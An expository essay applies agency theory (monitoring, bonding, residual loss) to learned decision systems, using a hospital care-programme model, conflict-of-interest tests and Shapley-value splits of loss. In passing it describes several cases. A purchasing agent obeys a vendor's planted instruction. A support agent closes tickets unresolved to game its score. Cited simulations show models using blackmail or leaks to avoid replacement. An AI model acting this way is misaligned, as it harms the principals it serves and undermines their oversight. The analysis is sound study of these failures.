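# Sources of residual loss in algorithmic decision systems: objective, data, training and verification

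## What residual loss means and how a learned decision system works

An algorithmic decision system is a computer program that makes or recommends decisions on behalf of a person or an organisation. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, lenders to approve loans, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. In a learned system, a training program derives the decision rule from records of past cases. The decisions usually serve the organisation less well than they could have, often without anyone gaining from the difference. Residual loss is economists' name for the part of this shortfall that remains once the organisation has done all the checking that is worth its cost.

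### Agency costs

The name comes from the theory of the company. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, used it to explain why a company loses value once its manager owns only part of it. They define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people (the principal) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service for them and hand over some authority to make decisions. If both sides look after their own welfare, the agent will not always decide as the principal would like. The principal can respond by paying for monitoring. The agent can spend money too, on what Jensen and Meckling call bonding: a guarantee against certain harmful acts, or a promise of compensation if they happen. Even so, the agent's decisions will usually differ somewhat from the ones that would serve the principal best, and the money value of that difference to the principal is the residual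 loss. Added together, the three make up agency costs:

agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Their main example is an owner-manager who sells part of his firm. While he owns all of it, a dollar spent on a plusher office costs him a dollar. After he sells, say, 40 per cent, the same dollar costs him 60 cents, so he spends more on himself and the firm's value drops from V\* to V′. If nobody can monitor him, the whole drop, V\* − V′, is residual loss. If the outside shareholders can pay for audits and budget limits, his extra spending shrinks and the firm's value partly recovers, to V″. The remaining gap, V\* − V″, is the monitoring bill plus the extra spending that monitoring did not stop, and only that spending is residual loss. Jensen and Meckling assume that each further dollar of monitoring stops less spending than the one before, so some residual loss remains at the point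 where another audit would cost more than it saves.

A footnote in the paper specifies that the divergence is measured "given the optimal monitoring and bonding activities". Residual loss therefore depends on the cost of checking, and cheaper audits can reduce it even if the agent doesn't change. If a principal skips a check that would have been worth its cost, the damage it would have prevented is, strictly speaking, neglect and not residual loss. In practice, nobody knows the optimum exactly, so an evaluator normally observes the shortfall under the existing checks and then has to argue how much of it better checking would have removed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses a looser quantity, agency loss, which is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system did.

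Jensen and Meckling's agent is a person rather than a trained model, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the economic concept of agency covers a broader range of situations than the common law of agency. Monitoring applies to machines fairly easily, because Jensen and Meckling include budget restrictions and operating rules as well as observation. A cap on how many patients a model may enrol is monitoring in their sense. Bonding is harder to apply, since a model has no money to pledge. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat constraints that developers build into the system as bonding, though a vendor's promise to pay for damage would be closer to the original meaning. They also hold that residual loss can arise without any divergence of interests, but whether such a loss still counts as agency loss is open to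 dispute.

The standard of comparison for a model is the benchmark rule, the decision rule that would best serve the principal's intended outcome using only the information available at the moment of decision. Without that restriction, bad luck would count as loss. If a bus hits a patient whose records showed nothing wrong, no rule could have put her on a list for extra care the month before, so her absence from the list is not a failure of the system. It would be a failure if her records had shown three untreated conditions and the system had not taken them into account.

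### From past records to a decision

American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex health problems. Places are limited, so many health systems use a model to rank the candidates. A simple version of such a model is enough to introduce all the parts of a learned decision system.

Developers begin with a table of past patients, one row for each. The columns that go into the model are called features. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026), for instance, uses 29 features, each a yes or no for one condition, such as heart failure, diabetes or depression. The choice of features has consequences. The Framingham diabetes score, a chart that a health practitioner can fill in by hand, covers only a few risk factors, and *Data-Driven Allocation of Preventive Care With Application to Diabetes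 Mellitus Type II* (2023) treats the omitted ones as an opportunity for better prevention. Information in the records still counts as available when the model leaves it out, so the benchmark rule can use it.

Another column holds the label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict. Suppose the label is "yes" if the patient's care cost more than some fixed sum in the following year, and "no" otherwise.

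A loss function scores a model's mistakes during training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as a function that takes a prediction and the true value and returns a number. The simplest one returns 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Models that output probabilities commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the true answer was yes, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gave yes a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the average loss over all the rows, which is called the training loss.

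Some choices govern this process without coming out of it. These are the training settings. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general problem as finding the model that minimises

average loss on the training cases + λ × penalty

where the penalty typically favours simpler models and λ is a number that sets its weight. With a large λ the model stays simple and may miss real patterns. With a small λ it follows the training cases closely, accidents included. The size of the model, the moment at which training stops, the extra weight on some kinds of error and the random seed are settings as well.

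The finished model produces a predicted probability for each new patient, and the decision threshold turns that probability into a decision. If places are plentiful, the harms of the two possible errors determine where the threshold should be. Suppose that missing a patient whose true answer is yes does nine times as much harm as wasting a place on a no. If wasting a place counts as one unit of harm, enrolling someone with probability p of a yes has an expected harm of 1 − p, and leaving that person out has an expected harm of 9p. Enrolment is better when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which is when p is above 0.1.

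If places are scarce, capacity sets the threshold. *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (2019) works through an example with a population of one million members, where a cut-off of 93 per cent admits the 500 members with the highest scores. The programme costs $5 million, or $25,125 for each member who becomes a high-cost claimant. This implies that about 199 of the 500 choices were right, so a score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance of being right. A conventional rule-based system found about 10 high-cost claimants, at $500,000 each.

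The threshold is followed by an action, which is a place in the programme, and then by an outcome, which is whatever happens to the patient's health. The hospital cares about the outcome, but the training table doesn't include it and records last year's bills instead.

### Where loss gets in

Loss can enter such a system through its objective, its data or its training, and verification then affects how much of it survives.

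The objective covers the label and the loss function, and in the care programme it is far from the purpose. The hospital wants to know who will benefit most from extra help, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes two substitutions: designers assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and then they measure need by the cost of care. But two equally sick patients will have different costs if one of them has poorer access to care. In a widely used commercial system of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. An insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending could use the same label and lose little, so how good a label is depends on what the principal using it wants.

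Data causes loss even when the label is the right one, because the training table is only a sample, often a skewed one, of the cases the system will later handle. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. It associates foliage with insects and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. Hospital records can mislead in the same way. If all the patients in the table had regular check-ups, a short list of diagnoses meant good health, but it may not for a patient who never sees a doctor.

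Training is the third source of residual loss. The developers may have picked a family of models too simple for the real pattern, or stopped the computation early, sometimes on purpose. Maier and colleagues conclude from such limits, and from the finiteness of data, that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective perfectly, however well the developers specified it. That seems right, but it concerns only whether an error exists, not how large it is. An error in a predicted probability does the hospital no harm unless it moves someone across the threshold.

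### Why a low training loss proves little

Residual loss, training loss and the regression residual used in statistics have similar names but are not interchangeable. A regression residual is the difference between the recorded label and the prediction for a single case. Training loss describes how well a model fits the labels in its own training table. It does not determine even how well the model will predict the same label for new cases. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* plots the error on the training data and the true error as separate curves, and their lowest points lie in different places. Residual loss concerns the value of decisions to the principal, which neither of the other two measures.

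This example uses invented numbers to show the difference. Four patients compete for two places in the programme. The second column gives the health each patient would gain from it, in arbitrary units, which can be calculated from the diagnoses on file. Model 1 learned from a label for high spending, and Model 2 from a label for patients who would gain at least five units.

| Patient | Health gain | High spending next year | Model 1's probability | Model 2's probability |
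|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | no | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| B | 8 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | yes | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| D | 1 | no | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Model 1 is almost perfect by the measure it was trained on. Every regression residual is 0.01 in size, and the training loss (the average negative logarithm) is about 0.01. It enrols B and C, who gain 11 units between them. The benchmark rule would enrol A and B, who gain 18, so Model 1 leaves the hospital 7 units short. Model 2's predictions are uncertain for everyone, and its training loss is about 0.51, roughly fifty times higher. Yet it enrols A and B, so the hospital loses nothing.

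Under Jensen and Meckling's footnote, whether Model 1's 7 units count as residual loss depends on the cost of checking its list. Suppose a nurse could read all four files and would swap A for C. If her time costs the equivalent of 2 units, the hospital should pay for it, which makes agency costs 2 and residual loss zero. If her time costs 9 units, the hospital should leave the list alone, and all 7 units are residual loss.

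### Why verification is different

The wrong label caused the error in that example, and the nurse's reading of the files determined whether it reached a patient. Generally, deviations arise from the objective, the data or the training, and verification mostly determines how much of a deviation survives and for how long.

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent, a program that reorders supplies on its own authority. The agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, then buys forty times at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. The page caused the first bad order, and most of the other thirty-nine followed because the review was only monthly. With a weekly review and a steady pace of ordering, there would have been about ten bad orders in all. These numbers would be the same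 for an honest misprint, though in this case the vendor clearly had an interest in the result.

Checking can also cause harm. Suppose a reviewer notices that patient A on Model 2's list has hardly any medical bills, concludes that the model made a mistake, and gives A's place to C. The total gain falls from 18 to 11 because of the review, not because of the objective, the data or the training.

A check is also useful only if it measures the right outcome. If the hospital tests Model 1 by looking up whether the patients it chose went on to have high bills, the hospital will find that both did, and patient A will still be without a place.

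## Ruling out a conflict of interest

The hospital lost 7 units of health with Model 1 because the model was trained on the wrong label. The harm to patients is the same whether or not anyone profited from that label. Whether someone did still matters to the hospital, because a vendor who gains from an error may resist correcting it, while one who made an honest mistake will probably be glad to hear of it.

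### Loss without self-interest

Jensen and Meckling define residual loss by comparing the agent's decisions with the best ones, without reference to motives. They assume that self-interest causes the difference, but the definition still applies when something else causes it.

Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, worked out what agency theory predicts if agents are honest and dutiful. With one exception, the predictions were essentially the same as those of the standard theory, and he suggested that effects economists commonly attribute to self-seeking may come from the agency relationship itself. His subtitle names two such problems, "honest incompetence and the specification of objectives". A fund manager may try hard and still be bad at picking shares. Another may be excellent at it but buy risky shares for a client who wanted safe ones, because the client only asked for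 good returns. Hendry's result concerns the predictions of a theory, so it doesn't show how many real failures are honest. But it does mean that a failure of the predicted kind is only weak evidence of selfishness, since an honest agent would mostly have produced it too.

Organisations already depend on agents they trust to be honest. The American Interest's *principled agents* (2013) points out that nobody pays doctors, architects or software engineers by the piece, because the quality of such complex work is too hard to measure, and that employers rely largely on professional standards instead. Even an honest, conscientious doctor can misread a scan.

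Legal writers have given both kinds of explanation. One source quoted in *Governing AI Agents* traces agency costs to an agent who lacks the owner's incentives to work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, says that a principal's control is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A trained model is about as close to an automaton as an agent can get, but it also executes commands imperfectly.

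### How a machine's decisions diverge

Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, apply agency theory to systems that choose on a user's behalf, such as film recommenders. They assume that such a system optimises an objective but cannot form preferences independent of its design, or deliberately conceal them. Its choices diverge from what the user wants because it represents his preferences imperfectly. For example, a user may believe he is choosing exciting action films, while the presence of flames, smoke or damaged buildings predicts his choices better. The two descriptions cover nearly the same films among those he has picked so far, but a larger catalogue includes films that fit only one, so the system might recommend a sombre documentary about a house fire. Dowding and Taylor call this "shirking", in inverted commas because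 the system has no selfish motive.

Inspecting the system won't always show whether a bad recommendation is innocent in this way. Dowding and Taylor use Burrell's (2016) division of opacity into three kinds. The first is secrecy, where a company hides how its algorithm works. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code may be public but most users can't read it. The third is complexity, where a large model builds its own way of classifying things, which even experts with full access may not be able to follow. Dowding and Taylor say that ChatGPT performs about 175 billion calculations to pick its next word. An engineer could in principle check each one, but would be redoing the work that the machine was supposed to save.

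Secrecy and illiteracy leave a company better informed than its users, and it can exploit that. Dowding and Taylor's example is an online shop that steers customers towards products with a higher markup. Complexity means that even the company only partly understands its system. The resulting errors sometimes hurt the users and sometimes the company, so both want them fixed. Secrecy alone proves little about motives, because a company may keep a spam filter secret to make it harder for spammers to beat.

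Many commercial systems are also "double agents" that serve both the user and the company. A user who gets a bad recommendation from one can't readily tell whether to blame the company or the model.

Studies of language-model agents describe many failures without mentioning motives. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines a planning failure as a plan that diverges from the delegated task, for example by leaving out an objective, and an environment adaptation failure as a sound plan that the agent doesn't revise when circumstances change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 56 incidents in which an agent's behaviour drifted from its role or from what the user currently wanted. In the 43 that involved less autonomous systems, the most common cause was material the agent had carried over from earlier exchanges. These classifications don't cover who benefited, so they can't rule out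 a conflict of interest, but the carried-over material explains such incidents well enough without one.

### What counts as agency loss

Researchers largely agree that a machine can fail its principal without having interests of its own, but they disagree about whether to call the result agency loss.

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that residual loss can arise without divergent interests, and they name three sources. The specification gap arises because a principal can't write an objective out completely, so an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. The information gap arises because the agent uses material that the principal never sees and would have rejected. With hidden action, the principal sees outcomes but not the steps that produced them. They argue that incentive pay, the standard remedy for wayward managers, doesn't help with any of the three. Hidden action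 looks out of place in this list, because it lets a bad decision go unnoticed but doesn't cause it.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, agrees that agency loss can occur without self-interest but defines it more narrowly. Ferreira doesn't count failures in which a system stays within its mandate but lacks an ability, receives incomplete evidence or meets an unexpected disturbance. The conditions of delegation must have contributed to the failure, for instance when an incomplete proxy replaces the goal as the mandate is turned into something the system can act on. On this view, a program shows agency loss if it ranks patients by cost when the hospital meant need, but overlooking a faint tumour on a scan is simply an error.

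*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* sets a stricter condition for applying the theory, requiring both unequal information and conflicting goals. The paper argues that unequal information alone is harmless because agents whose incentives fully align with the principal's report truthfully. That doesn't follow, since an honest agent can be mistaken and report something false. The paper's own definition of agency loss is also loose enough to include honest mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also defines the principal-agent problem by motivations that are misaligned with the principal's, but it acknowledges that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda and may still behave in undesirable ways.

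The broad definition, which counts residual loss whatever its cause, works best for judging a real system. An evaluator can usually measure a shortfall long before she can establish anyone's motives, and a narrower definition would require her to establish the motives first.

Ferreira's boundary is also hard to apply. If a program overlooks faint tumours because the hospital bought a small model to save money, one could argue that the failure is incapacity or that it is a fault in the delegation, and the harm to patients is the same either way. Some of the failures that Ferreira wants to exclude are already left out of the total, because the benchmark rule uses only the information available at the time. The broad definition does not identify causes, however, so checking for a conflict of interest has to be a separate step.

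### A test for conflicting interests

To rule out a conflict of interest, the evaluator considers whether the deviation would remain if every party wanted exactly what the principal wants. The parties are all those who can influence the decisions, including the developer, the vendor, the staff who use the system, the people it judges and any outsiders who supply its data. The evaluator assumes that they had shared the principal's wishes from the start of the project and acted accordingly, with the same skills, means and access to information. If the deviation would disappear, it came from a conflict of interest, and if it would remain, it is an error. Often only part of it would disappear.

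Whether a loss comes from a conflict of interest matters because the remedies differ. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* describes a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the higher yield from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing from extra effort, so he slacks, and the owner expects $1,000 before wages. With a $100 bonus for the higher yield, the miner works hard, and the owner expects about $1,433 before wages but after paying the bonus. If the miner had instead been working hard all along but digging in the wrong place because of a bad map, the bonus would cost the owner money without improving the yield.

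Tighter control can itself do harm. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue in *The governor's dilemma* that a principal who emphasises control limits the agent's competence and risks policy failure, but that emphasising competence gives opportunistic agents freedom to manoeuvre. A hospital that responds to a vendor's honest error by restricting what the vendor may do could end up with a worse model.

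Nobody can change what all the parties want, so the evaluator has to look for indirect evidence. Dowding and Taylor's point about complexity suggests that unintended errors should hurt the company about as readily as its users, whereas errors caused by a conflict of interest should mostly favour the company. But a pattern that favours the company doesn't prove a conflict. The cost label in the care programme disadvantages patients with poor access to care, and it would do so even if nobody gained. Better evidence comes from removing the suspected cause and running the system again.

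### Four cases

A conflict of interest is clearest when a vendor tunes a recommender for its own margin. In an invented example, an online shop recommends one of three products to a customer, who is the principal. The shop ranks the products by the sum of their predicted value to the customer and its own margin. Its data would have been enough to predict all three values correctly.

| Product | Value to customer | Predicted value | Shop's margin | Ranking score |
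|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The shop recommends B, which is worth 8 to the customer, although C would be worth 12. If the shop wanted what the customer wants, it would drop the margin from its formula and recommend A, which is worth 10. By the test, 2 of the 4 lost units come from a conflict of interest and the other 2 from the bad prediction for C. But this split depends on removing the margin before correcting the prediction. If the shop corrects the prediction and keeps the margin, C scores 13 and ranks highest, so the whole loss disappears even though the conflict of interest remains.

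Applicants who game a score also create a conflict of interest, even if the lender and its developer agree about everything. Suppose a lender's model uses card balances. Some applicants find out, clear their cards with a friend's money the day before they apply, and run the balances up again a week later. They wouldn't do this if they wanted what the lender wants. Someone who pays off the cards for good may have become a safer borrower, in which case there is no deviation to explain. The case of the purchasing agent that obeyed a vendor's planted instruction also involves a conflict of interest, because the vendor counts as a party under the test. Darapaneni and colleagues use this case to illustrate loss without divergent interests, but that description fits only the buyer and its agent.

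The loss from using a cheap proxy may or may not come from a conflict of interest. Suppose a vendor builds the care-programme model for a fixed fee and trains it on billing records because collecting proper health measurements would cost $50,000. If those measurements would have been worth $200,000 to the hospital, a vendor that shared the hospital's aims would have collected them, so the loss comes from a conflict of interest. If they would have been worth only $30,000, that vendor would also have used the billing records, so a conflict of interest did not cause the loss. A vendor that sincerely believed bills were a good measure of need made an honest error, even if the error saved it money.

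Language models sometimes raise their score without doing the task. The support agent that closes tickets unresolved would be an example if its score counted closed tickets. The customers, the company and the developer all wanted the problems solved, so aligning their interests would not remove the deviation, and the fault lies in the objective. The model's pursuit of a high score does not by itself make it a party with a conflicting interest. If it did, removing the conflict would mean imagining that the model pursued solved tickets, which is the same as imagining that its training had gone right, and every badly chosen objective would count as a conflict of interest. A model should count as a party only if there is separate evidence that it has an aim of its own, such as pursuing the same end where the score doesn't reward it, or concealing what it does.

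*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that such evidence exists, citing simulations in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results make it unsafe to assume, as Dowding and Taylor do, that no system can have aims apart from its design. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary shortfalls, because the simulations confronted the models with a threat or a conflict of goals. When a model ranks patients badly, a bad label is a far more likely cause than separate aims.

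### Where the test gives no clear answer

The test assumes a single principal, but many systems have more than one. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a chain in which the client is the wealth manager's principal, and the manager is both the client's agent and the AI system's principal. If the manager instructs the system to favour the firm's own funds, the system does what the manager wants by complying, but the manager has a conflict of interest in serving the client. An evaluator can handle this by identifying each principal and running the test separately for each.

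It isn't possible to give all the parties a single set of wishes if two principals with equal authority want incompatible things. A welfare office may have orders from one ministry to pay every claim within a week and from another to prevent every overpayment. No system could satisfy both ministries. Somebody has to rank the two demands before it makes sense to ask whether the office's model falls short.

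Indifference is also difficult to judge, because the test can depend on a guess about what someone who cared would have done. Suppose a developer never tested the care-programme model on patients who rarely see a doctor. Someone who cared as much as the hospital does might have thought of it, or might have overlooked it too. Permissions raise the same difficulty. In 44 of the 695 cases that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies, authority that a user had granted for one purpose gradually extended to broader activities. Perhaps nobody thought to build in an expiry date, or perhaps the company earned more without one.

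In cases like these, correcting the fault and watching what happens is often easier than arguing about motives. A developer who hadn't thought of the missing patients will usually add them once someone points them out. If the fault keeps coming back in new forms, each time to the same party's advantage, the hospital has good reason to look at the contract.

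## Measuring the total shortfall and splitting it by source

Once the hospital is satisfied that nobody profits from its model's errors, it still needs to know how large the loss is and which part of the system to repair first. Both answers depend on the benchmark rule, which is the best rule possible with the available information.

### Choosing the benchmark rule

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a formula for the expected payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker. In simplified notation it is

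R(S) = average over s of [ max over d of E(payoff of d, given s) ]

S is the set of signals the decision-maker can see, s is one possible value of S, such as a particular patient's record, and d is a decision. The decision can depend on the record, because the maximum is taken separately for each s, but not on what happens afterwards, because the expectation E averages over the possible outcomes first.

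Suppose two patients have identical records, there is one place left, and exactly one of them will end up in hospital next year unless she gets it. Someone who could see the future would prevent one admission. Someone with only the records has an even chance of choosing correctly, so the benchmark is half an admission prevented on average. A model that picks either patient meets this benchmark, even if it picks the wrong one. The other half is lost because the future is unknown, so it doesn't count as residual loss.

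The benchmark rule also has to operate under the same limits as the system. If a programme has 1,000 places, a rule that enrols 3,000 patients would do more good only because the programme would spend more money.

Better information raises the benchmark. If a blood test would let the best rule prevent 215 admissions a year instead of 200, the information gain is 15. That is the most the test could add, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions that people who misinterpret a signal will get less from it. Those 15 admissions don't count toward the shortfall of a model that lacks the test results, because whether the hospital should have bought the test is a separate question about its budget.

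Other definitions set the standard lower or higher. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark for people who receive a model's advice. Its ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's first opinion and the model's recommendation, but can only choose between the opinion and the recommendation. This works well for studying how people use advice, but it is too lenient for judging a whole system, because if the doctor and the model both overlook a patient, the ideal decision-maker can't give her a place either.

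Ferreira defines the shortfall as the value of the best behaviour the agent's mandate allowed minus the value of what the agent did, with both values based on whatever the evaluator can establish about the situation. This measure reveals when an assistant misjudged its user's condition, but it can also penalise the assistant for facts it could not have known.

Nobody can calculate the benchmark rule exactly for real patients. An evaluator has to use the best known rule instead, so the measured loss will usually be too low. If someone later finds a rule that prevents 10 more admissions, the measured loss rises by 10 even though the system hasn't changed.

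### A split that adds up

Let V(rule) be the expected value of a rule to the principal. Then

residual loss = V(benchmark rule) − V(rule in use after checks)

In this invented example, a care programme has 1,000 places for 10,000 patients, and V is the number of hospital admissions that a rule prevents in an average year. Three other rules lie between the benchmark rule and the one in use. Comparing each rule with the one before it shows how much each change reduces V.

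| Rule | Admissions prevented | Loss from this step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rule | 200 | | |
| Best rule for the proxy | 150 | 50 | objective |
| Same proxy, learned from the recorded data | 125 | 25 | data |
| Model as trained | 110 | 15 | training |
| Model after human review | 130 | −20 | verification |

The proxy is next year's medical bills, which differ from medical need. The best rule for the proxy predicts those bills as accurately as a patient's records allow. The next rule is the best that any training could produce from the hospital's table of past cases. The trained model falls short of that rule because of its training settings. Nurses then review the model's choices and correct some of them.

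The residual loss is 200 − 130 = 70, which expands into

[V(benchmark) − V(proxy)] + [V(proxy) − V(data)] + [V(data) − V(model)] + [V(model) − V(reviewed)] = 50 + 25 + 15 − 20 = 70

Each middle rule's figure is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The parts would therefore add up to the total even if the hospital had measured the middle rules badly, so a correct total is no evidence that the split is right. The figures are also long-run averages, and chance could easily move a single year's count by 10 or 15, about as much as the whole loss from training.

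The loss from the objective can't be negative, because no rule with the same information beats the benchmark rule, but the losses from the other sources can be. Suppose bills overstate the needs of patients on expensive routine treatments, and the hospital's records omit those treatments. The faulty records would then produce a better rule than complete ones, and the loss from data would be negative.

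The nurses' time is also an agency cost. If it is worth as much to the hospital as preventing 10 admissions, and the hospital spends nothing on bonding, agency costs are 70 + 10 = 80. Without the review they would be 90, all of it residual loss, so the review is worthwhile. This assumes that no better review would be worth its cost. Otherwise, part of the 70 would be neglect. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the same trade-off for AI agents in general, in which giving an agent wider powers reduces the principal's monitoring costs but raises the residual loss.

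### Why the split depends on order

The table adds the proxy before the recorded data, but the hospital could equally add the recorded data first. Suppose a model with the right objective, learned from the recorded data, would prevent 160 admissions.

| | Ideal data | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Right objective | 200 | 160 |
| Proxy | 150 | 125 |

Changing the objective first moves the figure from 200 to 150, and changing the data then moves it to 125, so the objective accounts for 50 and the data for 25. Changing the data first moves it from 200 to 160, and changing the objective then moves it to 125, so the data accounts for 40 and the objective for 35. The total is 75 in either order.

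The two splits differ because the faults in the objective and the data overlap. One fault alone would lose 50 admissions and the other 40, which adds up to 90, but together they lose only 75. For example, a woman who rarely sees a doctor has low bills, so the proxy ranks her low. The training table also contains few patients like her, so a model with the right objective might misjudge her as well. She can lose her place only once, and the calculation attributes that loss to whichever fault it introduces first.

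Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why a forecast of credit losses has changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the common method, called walk analysis. An analyst replaces the old inputs with the new ones, one at a time, and reruns the forecast after each replacement. The amounts assigned to the inputs always add up exactly to the whole change, but each amount varies with the order of replacement. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) trace changes in quantities such as a retailer's inventory to their causes. In *Why did the distribution change?*, they warn that a split of this kind is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

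Both papers turn to the Shapley value, which averages each source's contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. The hospital has two orders to average:

objective: (50 + 35) / 2 = 42.5
data: (25 + 40) / 2 = 32.5

Budhathoki and colleagues explain that no other division satisfies all four of these conditions: the parts add up to the total; sources that always contribute equally get equal amounts; a source that never makes a difference gets zero; and if the total is the sum of two separate payoffs, each source's part is the sum of its parts of those payoffs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same average to explain why a model performs differently on new data, and assigns none of that difference to features of the data that haven't changed.

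The calculation grows quickly because k sources have 2^k combinations. The care programme has three sources before the review, so there are eight combinations, but the example gives values for only five. The hospital therefore can't yet average the 15 admissions lost in training, which come last in both orders.

Some combinations may be impossible to run. If the hospital never recorded anyone's medical needs, it can't train a model for the right objective on its recorded data, so the figure of 160 is a guess. Mei and Lin recommend combining inputs that depend on each other in this way, so the hospital would report a joint loss of 75 for its objective and data.

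Averaging the results from two reference groups can also hide a disagreement between them. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, and the paper estimated how much of this gap came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. The estimate was 2.1 points with women as the reference group and −0.7 with men, though the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reporting only the average, 0.7 points, would hide the fact that the two estimates have opposite signs.

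Quintero and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 27 of the 139 sets of patients they analysed with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pre-trained model. Only 19 of those 76 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so many may be noise. They recommend always reporting both directions.

The overlap can also be reported separately, an approach that *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) adopts from Biewen. The hospital would then report 50 for the objective alone, 40 for the data alone and −15 for the overlap. The paper uses the analogy of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would make little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to one or the other based on which went into the cup first.

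To decide what to repair, the hospital should start from its current system. Correcting the objective while keeping the recorded data gains 160 − 125 = 35 admissions. Correcting the data while keeping the proxy gains 25. Correcting both gains 75, 15 more than the separate gains combined. These figures assume that training and review have the same effects as before. The objective's Shapley value is 42.5, but none of these repairs gains that amount. The Shapley value is therefore a poor guide to what to fix, though it might be a reasonable way to divide responsibility between two contractors.

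### Splitting a loss by intervention

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures the steps of such a split by experiment. It tests programs that handle a merchant's payment problems in a simulation, where messages to four financial systems can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. Because the simulation is deterministic, if Sharma restores a lost message and reruns the same case, any change in the result must come from that message.

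Each program follows a policy, its rule for choosing actions. With "faults" standing for the message failures, the split is

loss = [loss with faults − loss without faults]
+ [loss without faults − reference policy's loss without faults]
+ reference policy's loss without faults

Sharma calls these parts the infrastructure effect, the policy differential and the reference-policy residual. The reference policy is the best available policy that doesn't use privileged information.

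Despite its name, the reference-policy residual is not residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Sharma measures losses against a position calculated with advance knowledge of when each payment will be resolved. No real program has that knowledge, so even an ideal one would fall short of that position, as the hospital's benchmark rule falls short of perfect foresight. The transactional policy lost an average of $31.37 per case, all of it reference-policy residual. If the reference is the best possible policy, transactional had no residual loss. Sharma acknowledges that the reference is a choice, and that a stronger one would shift some of the loss from the reference-policy residual to the policy differential.

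The infrastructure effect is negative when faults reduce the loss. It was −6.8 per cent of the total loss for an "optimistic" policy, which ships the goods at the first sign of payment, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from shipping too soon. The policy differential was negative in 6.9 per cent of cases, reaching −$1,442.60 in one of them, because a policy that is worse overall can still do better than the reference on a single case. These negative amounts and the −20 for the nurses' review can't be read as shares of a whole.

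The effects of different faults also often overlapped. In one case the program lost $28 after one message went missing and another arrived out of order. Repairing either fault would have removed the whole loss, so adding the savings from each repair gives $56. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each fault. In 27.8 per cent of the cases with infrastructure losses, the savings from separate repairs did not add up to the total.

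A split can assign loss only to the sources it includes. Sharma also tested a method that could change the program's actions but not the messages. In the cases where message faults caused the loss, this method attributed the entire $114,383.40 to the program, and its suggested repairs recovered nothing. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it left data out of its list. The fall from 150 to 110 would then look like 40 admissions lost in training, and the hospital might spend a year adjusting training settings to recover only 15.

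The parts added up in all 3,852 cases that Sharma checked, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of reference. The percentages come from a simulator rather than real payment systems, and the tests didn't include language models, whose behaviour can vary between runs. A hospital can't replay a year with different records, so its figures for the middle rules will be estimates.

### Comparing the system with not delegating

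Whether the hospital should keep the system depends on how it compares with the alternative, which the residual loss of 70 admissions doesn't measure. Suppose its doctors, choosing patients without a model and at no extra cost, would prevent 90 admissions. The reviewed model prevents 130, or 120 after subtracting the cost of review, so the hospital gains 30 by using it. If the doctors would prevent 125, the hospital should leave the choice to them, although the system's residual loss would still be 70.

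The hospital should also consider using the model without review. Guo and colleagues use the better of the person alone and the model alone as their baseline. Here the model alone is better, with 110 admissions, so the reviewed system is ahead by only 10.

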